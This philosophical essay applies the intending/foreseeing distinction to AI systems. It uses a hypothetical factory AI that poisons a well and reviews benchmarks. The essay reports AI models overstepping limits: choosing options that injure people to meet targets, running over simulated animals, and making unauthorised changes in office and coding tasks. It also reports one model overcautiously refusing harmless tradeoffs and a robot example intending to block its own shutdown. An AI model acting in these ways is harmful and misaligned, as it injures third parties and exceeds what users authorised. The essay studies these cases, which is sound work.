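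Other philosophers think that intentions matter when we assess an agent's reasoning but not when we ask whether an act is permissible. The Stanford entry attributes a view of this kind to T. M. Scanlon. Breaking a promise, for example, is normally wrong because one made the promise. Selfish reasons for breaking it reflect badly on how the person decided, but they do not explain why breaking it was wrong. On this view, we could judge whether the factory should have run its plan by looking at the goods, the well and the alternatives, without considering the system's aims. Those aims would matter if we wanted to know what was wrong with how the system chose.

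### States, and agents that resemble them

The distinction between intending and foreseeing harm might also matter for some agents but not others. David Enoch argued in 2007 that it has no intrinsic moral significance when we judge the actions of a state, whatever we conclude about individuals. Some of the possible reasons for treating states differently apply to AI systems better than others.

States routinely make decisions with forecasts of the side effects in front of them. A government that raises a speed limit may have an estimate of how many more people will die. An AI system with near-perfect foresight would have even better forecasts, but that does little to show that foresight is enough for responsibility. The tactical bomber also knows how many civilians he will kill, and defenders of double effect think it matters whether he intends those deaths or only foresees them. Good forecasts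 would make that distinction irrelevant only if foresight alone were enough to make it irrelevant.

A better reason starts from a state's responsibilities. Private people can often say that some effect of their actions is not theirs to deal with. A government can seldom say this about effects on its own citizens, because looking after them is its job. It would be strange for a minister to dismiss road deaths as outside the purpose of a policy. Whether this reasoning applies to an AI system depends on what people have put it in charge of. A system that runs a region's water supply would be in much the same position as a government, since it is there to serve everyone who drinks the water. The factory system works for the factory's owner. It still has a strong reason not to poison the villagers, but so does any private manufacturer, so the comparison with a state adds little.

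A state may also lack intentions in the sense that matters. If intending harm is especially bad because a person's will is directed at something evil, it is unclear how this could apply to a legislature whose members voted for the same law for different reasons. The same doubt arises about a program that only scores predicted outcomes. But a program that works backwards from a goal could have more definite aims than a parliament, so the doubt would apply only to some designs.

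Even if all these reasons applied to a system, it might not intend every harm it foresaw. Enoch's conclusion is about how much the distinction between intending and foreseeing matters, not whether it exists. If his argument extended to the factory system, we could hold the system responsible for the poisoned well without first deciding whether it had intended the poisoning.

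## Whether ranking whole outcomes erases the difference between means and side effects

The doubt about whether a scoring program has aims at all is clearest for an *expected-utility maximiser*. It gives every possible outcome a score, called its utility, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and picks the act with the highest total. An agent with near-perfect foresight hardly needs the weighting, because it is almost sure what each plan will lead to.

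Ranking whole outcomes may leave no special place for side effects. If the factory system gives its goods 10 points and subtracts 3 for the poisoned well, only the total of 7 matters when it compares the plan with others. That total does not distinguish the plan's aim, the goods, from its side effect, the poisoning. One could conclude that the system acts for the sake of the whole outcome, and so intends all of it, or that it does not act for the sake of anything.

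Scores alone don't show which effects are means and which are side effects. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) tries to build double effect into a machine and gives each effect a positive or negative utility, but it has to add a separate symbol for "is a means to" because its underlying logic had no way to express this. Roughly, one effect is a mere side effect of achieving a second if we could remove the things involved in the first and still achieve the second. But an agent that predicts the results of its plans also has some model of what causes what, and a definition of intention can use that model.

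### Causal influence models and Bob's garage

A causal influence model is a diagram with formulas attached. It contains the agent's decision, the relevant events in the world, and the agent's utility. An arrow from one item to another means that the first directly affects the second, and a formula describes how. Background variables that the agent does not control represent chance, and a setting is a full list of their values. The setting and the decision together determine everything else in the model.

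We can also intervene in the model by setting an event by hand, ignoring the arrows that lead into it, and following the arrows that lead out to see what results. This lets us ask how an agent would fare in situations that could never arise, such as one where the factory is idle and the goods appear anyway.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases a definition of intention on such models. In its example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Arrows run from Bob's decision to the insurance payment and from the payment to his utility. An arrow also runs from his decision to the car, but none runs from the car to his utility.

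We can test whether Bob intended an effect by supposing that another act would also guarantee it, and checking whether that act would then be at least as good for him as the one he chose. If the insurer were going to pay him whatever he did, he would no longer want to burn down the garage, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed whatever he did, he would still want to burn down the garage, so he did not intend to destroy the car, however sure he was that it would burn.

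This *fix-the-outcome test* is related to Duff's failure test, in which we take an effect away from the act the agent chose and ask whether the act has partly failed. Here we instead add the effect to an act the agent rejected and ask whether the agent still has reason to prefer its original choice. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses the definition to distinguish deception from accidentally misleading someone. It restates the test as whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

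The test counts means as intended too. If the garage were going to burn down without Bob's help, the insurer would pay and he could stay at home. Ward and colleagues also describe a robot that, to fetch coffee, has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes. If any of these steps were guaranteed, the robot could skip it, so it intends each of them.

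### The full definition

Testing effects one at a time can miss some that an agent intends. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which Ward and colleagues build on, gives the example of Louis, who gains 50 units of utility if Rufus dies and another 50 if Sibella dies. He plants a bomb where the two are having lunch. He would still plant it to kill Sibella if Rufus were going to die anyway, and to kill Rufus if Sibella were. Testing each death separately therefore classifies neither as intended, though Louis clearly intends both.

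The solution is to test sets of effects. If we guarantee both deaths, Louis gets his 100 units without the bomb, so he gives up the plan. If we guarantee only one, he gets 50, which is not enough for him to give it up. We also have to keep irrelevant effects out of the set. If the bomb breaks a plate, guaranteeing both deaths and the broken plate would also make Louis give up the plan, even though the plate contributes nothing.

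Ward and colleagues' formal version uses the agent's own beliefs and utilities. An agent that follows a certain policy intentionally causes an effect, in a given setting, if three conditions hold:

1. The effect belongs to some set of effects, each paired with the settings in which we will guarantee it, and the given setting is among those for this effect.
2. Guaranteeing those effects in those settings would give some alternative policy at least as much expected utility as the agent's own policy has.
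3. No smaller set of effects or settings would be enough.

The settings matter when the outcome depends partly on luck. Suppose a spy sends false signals to lure submarines into a minefield, but sometimes a signal is lost and a submarine wanders into the mines by chance. The spy does not intentionally cause that, because it would have happened whatever the spy did. An agent that is certain what will happen has only one setting to consider, and the third condition then only excludes superfluous effects.

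### Paths from the decision to the score

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an effect only if its decision can influence the effect and the effect can influence the agent's utility.

If no path leads from an effect to the agent's utility, guaranteeing the effect cannot improve any alternative. Any set that passes the test with this effect in it would also pass without it, so the third condition excludes the effect. The third condition also excludes an effect if no path leads to it from the decision, because the effect is then the same whatever the agent does, and guaranteeing it changes nothing.

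This settles one version of the factory case. If the scoring formula has no term for the well, and nothing else in the formula depends on the well, then the well cannot affect the score. The system therefore does not intend to poison the well, even if it can predict the hour the poison will arrive. The same is true of the muddy patch by the gate.

But a path is not sufficient for intention. Ward and colleagues prove only that, for any diagram with such a path, *some* choice of formulas and probabilities would make the effect intended. A system that subtracts 3 points for a poisoned well and a system that adds 3 points both have a path from the decision through the well to the score, so we can tell them apart only by looking at the numbers.

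### What changed from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention in two steps. They first use a similar test to find which variables the agent intends to affect, such as whether a patient lives. They then say that the agent intends each of these variables to take the value that is best for the agent, among those it thinks its act could produce. If a surgeon performs a risky operation and the patient dies, this definition correctly implies that the surgeon intended the patient to live.

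Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition works less well for Ward and colleagues' example of a program that recommends videos. The program gets utility when the user keeps watching, so it chooses addictive videos. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program even more utility, although the program did nothing to cause it. Under the definition, the program intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep, because that is the best possible outcome, and does not intend the watching that its addictive videos produce. Ward and colleagues reverse both verdicts by guaranteeing effects in particular settings. They also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an effect, its decision was an actual cause of that effect according to the agent's own model.

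These disagreements are about luck, so they mostly disappear when the agent has near-perfect foresight. If a plan has only one possible result, that result is also the plan's best possible result, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second step makes no difference.

Neither definition solves the closeness problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the looping trolley, which stops only if it hits the man on the side track. Whoever pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, and intends the death as well if a single variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the man being hit without being killed.

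The same applies when the factory pumps solvent into the groundwater to clear its pipes. Whether the system intends to make the water undrinkable depends on whether its model distinguishes the water containing solvent from the water being undrinkable. A near-perfect predictor's model probably would.

### Adding oblique intent

These definitions might excuse too much for legal purposes. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to a Law Commission example in which a man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will die. Ashton gives him 100 units of utility for the payout, 1 for going shopping instead, and a negative amount for the deaths. If he could go shopping and still receive the payout, he would have 101 units and no reason to plant the bomb. The payout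 therefore explains his choice, and under this definition he did not directly intend the deaths.

Ashton accepts this but adds a definition of oblique intent. An agent that directly intends one outcome obliquely intends another if the other's probability exceeds a chosen threshold, either given the act or given that the agent gets what it intended. The second condition covers a bomb with only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding. The deaths are unlikely, but they are certain if the bomber's plan works, so he obliquely intends them.

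This definition does not refer to the agent's utility, so a court could apply it without working out what the agent wanted, as long as it knew that the agent directly intended something else. But like Bentham's category, on which it is modelled, it includes nearly everything that a near-perfect predictor causes. Ashton points out that the bomber obliquely intends not to go shopping, and finds this slightly strange. The factory system would obliquely intend to poison the well and to make the mud by the gate. The definition still distinguishes aims from side effects, because direct intent remains a separate category.

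### The factory case in numbers

This calculation applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the factory, a case they do not discuss. Suppose the system can either run its plan or leave the factory idle. The goods are worth 10 to it, running the factory costs *c*, and the poisoned well is worth *w*, which is negative if the system counts the poisoning as a loss. Running the plan scores 10 + *w* − *c*, and idling scores 0.

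If we guarantee the goods under idling, idling scores 10, because the system gets the goods without the running costs or the poisoning. If *w* is no greater than *c*, that score is at least as good as the plan's, so the goods alone explain the choice and we do not need to add the poisoning to the set. If *w* is greater than *c*, guaranteeing the goods is not enough to make idling as good as running the plan.

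| Value of the poisoning (*w*) | Running cost (*c*) | Running the plan | Idling with the goods guaranteed | Idling with the goods and poisoning guaranteed | Does the system intend the poisoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 9 | No |
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 | No |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 10 | 11 | No |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 10 | 11 | Yes |

In the bottom row, guaranteeing the goods alone is not enough, and neither is guaranteeing the poisoning alone, which would give idling a score of only 1. Guaranteeing both is enough, and no smaller set would do, so the third condition is met and the system intends the poisoning as well as the goods.

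When the poisoning is neutral or unwelcome, the third condition excludes it, whatever the particular numbers are. Guaranteeing the poisoning under another plan could never raise that plan's score, so any set of effects that passes the test with the poisoning in it also passes with the poisoning removed.

The probability of the poisoning doesn't affect whether the system intends it, either. A system that loses 1 point if the well is poisoned, and thinks this 60 per cent likely, subtracts 0.6 from the plan's expected score. If it becomes certain, it subtracts the full point. The poisoning gives it no reason to run the plan in either case. Certainty alone therefore doesn't make a neutral or unwelcome effect intended, provided that the effect has no useful consequences of its own. Ranking whole outcomes does not by itself make the system intend everything in the outcome it ranks highest.

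### Welcome side effects

The result in the bottom row of the table is harder to accept. That system values the poisoning, but it would have run the plan for the goods alone, with a score of 9.5. It is also strange that the result depends on the running cost. The value of the goods is the same in the last two rows, and so is the value of the poisoning, yet the system intends the poisoning only when the running cost is low. Idling saves the running cost, and a large enough saving makes up for losing the benefit of the poisoning.

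The same thing happens in Rozeboom's example of the woman who asks for a day off to see her son's parade and is glad that this will also distract her supervisor. Suppose that seeing the parade is worth 10 to her, and the distraction is worth 1. The test implies that she intends to distract her supervisor if the unpleasantness of asking subtracts only 0.5, but that she does not if it subtracts 2. Yet the unpleasantness of asking has no bearing on whether she is asking *in order to* distract anyone.

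Better prediction can also change whether the system intends an effect it welcomes. Suppose the poisoning adds 1 to the system's score and running the factory subtracts 0.6. If the system thinks there is an even chance that the waste will reach the well, the plan has an expected score of 9.9. Idling would score 10 if it were guaranteed to produce the goods, so the system does not intend the poisoning. If the system becomes certain that the waste will reach the well, the plan scores 10.4. That is more than idling would score even with the goods guaranteed, so the system now intends the poisoning, though only its forecast has changed.

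One response is to accept that welcome effects are sometimes intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a trolley case in which the man on the side track is planning to blow up ten other people. On their definition, someone who pulls the lever intends both to kill him and to save the five people on the main track, and they consider this the right answer.

Their verdict on Louis supports the same conclusion. He would have planted the bomb for either death alone, just as the factory system would have run its plan for the goods alone. It is more natural to say that Louis was aiming at both deaths, which he valued equally, than that the system was aiming at both the goods and the poisoning, when one was worth 10 and the other 1. But this difference is one of degree, and we can't tell from the utilities where a welcome extra becomes a second aim.

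### When a cleaner plan was available

Suppose the system could also have chosen a cleaner plan that makes the same goods and spares the well, but costs 3 instead of 2. If the system gives the well no weight, the original plan scores 8 and the cleaner plan scores 7, so the system chooses the original. A villager might take this as proof that the system meant to poison the well, since it could have made all the goods without doing so.

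The fix-the-outcome test does not support the villager. If we guarantee the poisoning under the cleaner plan, that plan still scores 7. If we instead guarantee the lower cost, it scores 8, the same as the original plan. The system therefore rejected the cleaner plan to avoid losing 1 point.

The system's choice shows that it would not give up one point to spare the well. A system that was indifferent to the well would make the same choice, and so would one that cared about it slightly and subtracted half a point for poisoning it. A system that subtracted three points would have switched plans. The choice is good evidence of how little the villagers matter to the system, but it does not show that the system was trying to harm them.

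Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, proposes a definition of direct intent that would support the villager. Under this definition, an agent counts as aiming at a foreseeable result if it had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause that result. Ashton defends this as what courts do in practice. Someone who knowingly points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires will find it hard to deny that the harm was the aim.

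But the shooter usually has no other plausible reason for firing, whereas the factory system has an obvious reason for rejecting the cleaner plan. Ashton's clause would also apply if there were no cleaner plan, because the system could have left the factory idle. Under that clause, almost every avoidable side effect would be directly intended.

The cleaner plan also shows that what an agent intends can depend on which alternative we compare its choice with. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with another job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let whoever applies their definition choose a reference set of alternatives, which might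 include doing nothing or doing what society considers moral. Peet's contrastive intentions depend on the alternatives in a similar way.

This choice can determine whether the system intends the poisoning when the poisoning is welcome. Suppose the poisoning is worth 1 and the original plan costs 2 to run. If the only alternative is to idle, the system does not intend the poisoning. Suppose we add the cleaner plan, which scores 7 against the original's 9. Guaranteeing either the original's lower running cost or the poisoning raises the cleaner plan's score to 8, and guaranteeing both raises it to 9. The definition requires only one alternative that needs the poisoning to match the original plan, so the system now intends the poisoning. This assumes that the model represents the running cost as a separate variable.

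The choice of alternatives also matters for Kamm's distinction between acting because an effect will occur and acting in order that it occur. Liao describes Kamm's example of a host who would give a party only if the guests would feel indebted enough to help clean up. If the only alternative is not to give a party, then guaranteeing the fun is enough to make that alternative as good as giving one, so Kamm is right that the host does not intend the guests to feel indebted.

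The same is true of the factory system that relies on the poisoned well to drive the villagers away before they complain about fumes. Guaranteeing the goods even if the system idles is enough to explain why it chose the plan over idling. But suppose the system could also have run the same plan with a free filter on its waste. The villagers would then have stayed and complained, and the factory would have been fined. If we guarantee the poisoning despite the filter, this alternative becomes as good as the original plan. The system therefore does intend to poison the well, compared with using the filter. This seems the better verdict, since the system would refuse a free filter in order to keep the well poisoned.

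### Whether utilities are reasons

These calculations treat the agent's utilities as its reasons for acting. But people often use a utility function merely to summarise choices. Saying that tea has more utility for someone than coffee may mean only that they would choose tea.

Imagine two factory systems that can each run a plan that produces goods and poisons a well. Both subtract 2 points for running the plan. The *additive* system gives 10 points for the goods and subtracts 3 for the poisoned well. The *all-or-nothing* system gives 7 points for the goods and the poisoned well together, and none for either alone. If the only options are running the plan and idling, both systems score running at 5 and idling at 0, so they always make the same choice. But if we guarantee the goods even when the factory idles, the additive system scores idling at 10, while the all-or-nothing system still scores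 it at 0. The all-or-nothing system gives points for the goods only if the well is also poisoned, so by the test it intends the poisoning, while the additive system does not.

Ashton raises a similar problem about the bombed plane. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires us to say how much the owner would value an insurance payout without an explosion, although this could not happen. If he gets utility only from a payout combined with an explosion, the definition implies that he intends both. But he would presumably prefer to get the money without destroying the plane. Ashton asks whether a utility function that covers such impossible combinations already contains information about causes.

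We therefore cannot tell what a system intends from a record of the choices it actually faced, because the test depends on combinations it never faced, such as an idle factory with a full warehouse. We could learn more from what the system would choose if it had other options. For example, if offered a free filter, the additive system would accept it and the all-or-nothing system would refuse. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition that relies on changes of this kind. If engineers wrote the scoring formula into the program, we could read it, though they may never have thought about how it scores impossible outcomes.

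Many agents have no such formula. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that agents do not "have" complete probabilities and utilities, and that constructing them takes work. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers programs that learn from rewards which actions to take, without using a model to plan ahead. It suggests we could plausibly say such a program desires a result, in Duff's sense, if training rewarded that result above others. But it concedes that saying the program has beliefs may be "stretching belief too far". The rewards shaped the program's choices during training, but the program need not use them when it acts.

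Rozeboom thinks that to intend an effect, a person must be committed to having the act serve that end. On this view, a person can believe that an act will have an effect, and desire that effect, without acting for its sake. A system that calculates utilities before every choice has forecasts that resemble beliefs and utilities that resemble desires, but it may still lack this commitment.

A designer could try to add this commitment by having the system record its goals separately from its scores. Computer scientists have used Bratman's ideas in this way to build agents with distinct beliefs, desires and intentions. But *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) says that they have not agreed on a formal definition of intention, and that a well-known textbook calls the attempt to find one "the road to hell". *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) develops a logic that drops some of the usual rules under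 which an agent intends the side effects of whatever it intends. It also takes account of the decision problem the agent is trying to solve.

A factory system could keep a separate record of its goals that listed making the goods but not poisoning the well, however much it valued the poisoning. But the record would be reliable only if the goals on it explained the system's choices. If two plans made the same goods at the same cost, and the system chose one because it poisoned the well, a record that listed only the goods would be wrong about why the system chose that plan.

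## Whether better prediction takes away an AI system's excuse

Being certain that its plan will poison the well does not make the factory system intend the poisoning, unless the poisoning is useful or welcome to it. The excuse of incidental harm consists of three pleas: "I was not aiming at it", "I did not know" and "I could not avoid it". A defender of the system can keep the first plea however good the system's forecasts become. The other two are less secure because they depend on what the system can predict and which plans it can find.

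### "I did not know"

Google DeepMind, one of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, uses knowledge to sort the harms such systems might cause. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call a harm a *mistake* if the system did not know that its outputs would lead to harmful consequences that the developer did not intend. Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. If the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, they call this *misalignment*. (They have separate categories for harm that a user asks for, and for harm that arises from many parties acting together when no single one is at fault.)

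Neither definition refers to what the system was aiming at. Suppose an early version of the factory system has a poor model of groundwater and poisons the well without expecting to, which counts as a mistake. Engineers then improve only the groundwater model. If the new version runs the same plan, now expecting the poisoning, the harm counts as misalignment, although the system's goals and scoring formula have not changed.

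Shah and colleagues expect greater capability to reduce mistakes, since mistakes come from a lack of capability or information. But a system that learns to foresee a harm it used to cause by mistake may still cause it. Suppose the original plan might poison a well and produces goods worth 10 points, while a cleaner plan produces goods worth 8. A system that subtracts 3 points for a poisoned well, but sees only a 10 per cent chance of poisoning it, scores the original plan at 9.7 and runs it. If a better forecast makes the system certain of the poisoning, the score falls to 7 and the system switches to the cleaner plan. A system that subtracts only 1 point would score the original plan at 9.9 before the improvement and 9 after it, and would run it both times.

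Before the improvement, neither system foresaw the harm. That was a much better excuse for the system that subtracts 3 points. Its ignorance explains why it did harm, whereas the other system would have done the same thing even if it had known.

DeepMind's use of "know" is also broader than "foresee". On Shah and colleagues' definition, a system knowingly causes harm if it does so for *intrinsic reasons*. These are factors the system could in principle predict, so they must be present in the system or its training. A factor qualifies if engineers could train a probe, a small program that reads the system's internal activity, to detect it. A loan-approval system with a learned bias against a minority is therefore misaligned even if it could not put the bias into words. Extrinsic reasons lie in surroundings the system was not given information about, so an AI system that jokes about death to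 a user who happens to be at a funeral has made a mistake.

This definition is sensible for engineers, who need to know whether to look for a fault inside or outside the system, but it is less helpful for judging excuses. People often accept "I did not know" as a partial excuse from someone with an unconscious bias, but not from someone who had read the forecast. A factory system might contain all the information needed to work out where its waste will go, but never work it out. That system may "know" about the well in DeepMind's sense, but it does not foresee the poisoning in Sidgwick and Duff's sense.

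### Being able to foresee a harm and foreseeing it

A system can even have a reliable way of predicting what will happen and not use it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave an optional simulator to nine AI models that work with both images and text. In one set of tasks, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling in, the agent could at each step either act for real or try the action in the simulator first. This simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. In another set, the agent answered questions about pictures, and a video generator served as the simulator.

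Some of the models used the simulator in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Agents that did use it misused its predictions about 15 per cent of the time. Giving agents access to it, or requiring them to use it, sometimes lowered their performance by up to 5 per cent. In OpenAI's GPT family, the larger models used it less than the smaller ones, which Qian and colleagues attribute to greater confidence in their own reasoning. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be different for current systems.

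An agent that falls through the ice after ignoring an accurate simulator did not foresee the fall. The principle that an agent intends whatever it foresees as certain therefore does not apply to it, and neither does the package argument. But its excuse is that it did not check, which is weaker than having had no way of knowing. A human manager who leaves a groundwater survey unread is in the same position. The natural charge against both is negligence, which becomes more serious as checking gets easier and the possible harm gets worse.

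A system that does check may still get the answer wrong on the occasion that matters. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models gave the right answer 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average success rate for those five fell to 85.8 per cent. (Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these models probably do better on easy questions in general.)

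If errors were random, a model that was right 98 per cent of the time would get all sixteen answers right in only about 72 per cent of groups. The five best models all did better than that, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. A high average score therefore does not show that a system foresaw a particular harm, since groundwater might be one of its blind spots. Clustering also bears on the developers' own excuses, because they could find a recurring blind spot by testing more easily than a one-off random error.

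### "I could not avoid it"

More capable systems usually find more plans and predict their results better. Suppose that, before any deduction for poisoning the well, the best plan that poisons it scores 10 and the best clean plan scores 6. A system that spares the well then gives up 4 points. If a more capable system devises a clean plan that scores 9.5, it gives up only half a point by sparing the well. If it still poisons the well, it must be giving the villagers' water less than half a point of weight. The earlier comparison with a cleaner plan supported the same kind of inference, and greater capability puts a tighter limit on that weight whenever it narrows the gap between the two plans.

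Better prediction won't always reduce the number of points a system gives up by sparing the well. A more capable system might also discover a much higher-scoring way of poisoning it, worth 14 points, and sparing the well would then mean giving up more than before. But "I could not avoid it" would be false, and the defender would have to argue that avoiding the harm would have meant giving up too much. A duty to minimise foreseen harm also requires more of an agent that has more ways to do so.

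*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much fuel language models will use to avoid a harm. It put each of nine models in charge of two tractors harvesting corn on a simulated farm. When an animal or object blocked the route, the tractor stopped and the model chose whether to drive over it, swerve around it or take a long detour. Driving over an animal used no extra fuel. Swerving usually used 2 extra units, though about 22 per cent of swerves used none. Each tractor had enough fuel to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything, so none of the models could be excused on the ground that it was unable to avoid the animals.

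The field also contained rocks. Driving over one used 10 units of fuel and dented the tractor. The models hit at most 1 per cent of them, so they understood the controls and the fuel penalties. Each model played 30 shifts with instructions that its team would be scored on crops delivered, teamwork, and whether it behaved as a moral agent. The instructions did not define "moral" or mention animals. Each model then played the same 30 shifts with the references to morality removed. The table gives the percentage of encounters in which a model drove over the animal.

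| Model | Morality mentioned | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4 | 100.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8 | 98.8 |

The ninth model, Claude Sonnet 5, drove over 17.8 per cent of the animals when the instructions mentioned morality. Its other run was not comparable because its step-by-step reasoning was effectively off.

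GPT-5.6 Terra spared almost every animal in the first condition and also brought in more corn than any other model, so sparing the animals didn't require a much smaller harvest. Some models drove over animals even when swerving used no extra fuel, which an agent that gave the animals any weight would have had no reason to do. Others seem to have given them limited weight. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17 per cent of the animals when swerving used 1 unit of fuel and 38.7 per cent when it used 8. Brazilek and colleagues found no tendency for more capable models to spare more animals, so a system can get better at finding alternatives without becoming more willing to make sacrifices for them.

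The weight each model gave the animals also varied with its instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra went from sparing nearly everything to sparing nothing when a few words about morality were removed. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran over about 4 per cent of the animals or 39 per cent, depending on whether its instructions included a short section on how to drive the tractor. That section did not mention animals. If a harm shows how little weight a model gave the victims, the people who wrote its instructions may be partly responsible.

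The models also took corn from a neighbour's field, and mentioning morality made no significant difference to how much they took. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that this is because the game prompted the models about each animal but never about the theft. That fits the distinction between predicting an effect and seriously considering it. The list of available crops showed which were the neighbour's, but apparently this was not enough to make the models treat taking them as a moral choice.

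The results' implications for real farms are less clear. The instructions asked the models to act as though the shift were real, but several described it as a game in their reasoning. A model might give no weight to simulated pigs but considerable weight to real ones. If so, the models may not be indifferent to animals in general, but they could still have avoided the harm in the game.

### "I was not aiming at it"

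Better prediction doesn't make this plea less true, but it removes ignorance as an alternative explanation of what happened. When a manager meets a target by a method that injures workers, we may wonder whether the manager foresaw the injuries. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) tried to answer the corresponding question about language models in *MANAGERBENCH*.

In one set of scenarios, an AI system manages something, such as a farm, and has a target to meet. It must choose between an option that meets the target but harms people, for example by causing minor injuries to farm workers, and a safe option that does worse on the target. In a matching set, the only damage is to cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so a sensible manager would accept the damage.

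Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, chose the safe option in only 7 per cent of the scenarios where people could be hurt. GPT-4o chose it in 44 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56 per cent, GPT-5 in about 88 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 96 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's result is less impressive given that it met its target in only 13 per cent of the furniture scenarios. It seems to have been avoiding damage of any kind, not only harm to people.

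Simhi and colleagues asked the models which option was more harmful to humans, to test whether those that chose harm had failed to recognise it. On their scale, 1 meant the option serving the target was much more harmful and 4 meant neither was worse. People's ratings averaged 2.1, and the models' averages ranged from 1.1 to 3.0. Qwen-3-8B chose the harmful option most often and gave the most severe rating, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose it least often and gave the mildest. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the models' priorities are at fault, not their perception of harm.

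The ratings alone do not quite establish this, because the models gave them in answer to a separate question. They show that a model can recognise the harm, but not that it took the harm into account when it chose. Still, ignorance is not a plausible excuse here. The models did not have to predict the harm, because the options described it, and some responses acknowledged that the chosen option was harmful.

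The results also don't show that the models were trying to hurt anyone. The farm's harmful option would have served its purpose just as well if no worker had been injured, so by the failure test the injuries are side effects. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to achieve the goal because nothing else mattered, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the safe option less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 56 per cent. The instruction gave the model a reason to give less weight to injuries, but no reason to aim at them. These models probably weren't aiming at the harm, but that is a poor excuse because the options described the harm and included a safe alternative.

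The test offers only two options, so it doesn't show how the models would do if they could look for a third plan. A capable manager might find a way to meet the target without hurting anyone. A model that chooses the harmful option in the test might readily choose such a plan instead, just as the factory system would use a free filter.

### Harm that comes with a finished task

Outside such tests, nobody presents the agent with a labelled harmful option, and the person who gave it a task may notice only that the task is done. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It counts any change an agent makes without the user's authorisation as "collateral damage". Across 2,211 runs by 11 models, the agents achieved the user's goal 89.2 per cent of the time. Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2 per cent of all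 runs and in 12.8 per cent of those that achieved the goal. About half of the runs with collateral damage affected someone outside the user's workspace, for example because the agent emailed a customer.

These rates do not show that the agents foresaw any harm. Much of the collateral damage came from ambiguous requests. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but Alice has sent two emails with that subject, and the agent forwards one without asking which the user meant. Agents did something of this kind in 38.8 per cent of runs on ambiguous tasks. An agent that guesses may not notice that it is guessing, and if it does, it knows only that it might be wrong. When the request was clear, 4.1 per cent of the runs that achieved the goal included an unauthorised change.

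An unauthorised change may be harmless, and the agent may intend it, in which case it is not a side effect in the philosophers' sense. In another SABench task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and an agent may also add a comment to the company's internal ticket about it. The agent presumably adds the comment on purpose, as extra help. The collateral-damage rate therefore combines errors the agent did not foresee, effects it foresaw without aiming at them, and actions it intended but had no permission to take.

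The same is true of a newer test for coding agents, which are programs that write and run code. In *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that leading agents completed 95 per cent of the tasks, but only 37 per cent without causing the harm each task tested for. These rates are not estimates for everyday work, because Chen and colleagues adjusted ordinary tasks until an agent caused harm and kept the versions that led to harm.

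One task asks for a script that adds the contents of one file to another and does not add them again if someone runs it twice. The agent's script empties the first file after copying it, which the user never asked for. Chen and colleagues call this a harmful side effect. But the agent wrote in a code comment that this line was meant to avoid a second copy, and under its plan the script would have failed if the file had stayed full. By the failure test, the agent intended to empty the file, even if it did not intend to deprive the user of anything. The excuse "I was not aiming at it" would therefore be false of the emptied file, although the final state of the files, which is all some benchmarks check, would not distinguish this case from a real accident.

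### Who loses the excuse

The three pleas are worded as if the system were defending itself, but in practice the people who built or deployed it have to answer for the harm. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the worry that these people could escape liability too. Many areas of law make liability depend on the intent of whoever caused the harm. If AI programs have no intentions, a company might avoid liability by having a program do what an employee would otherwise have done.

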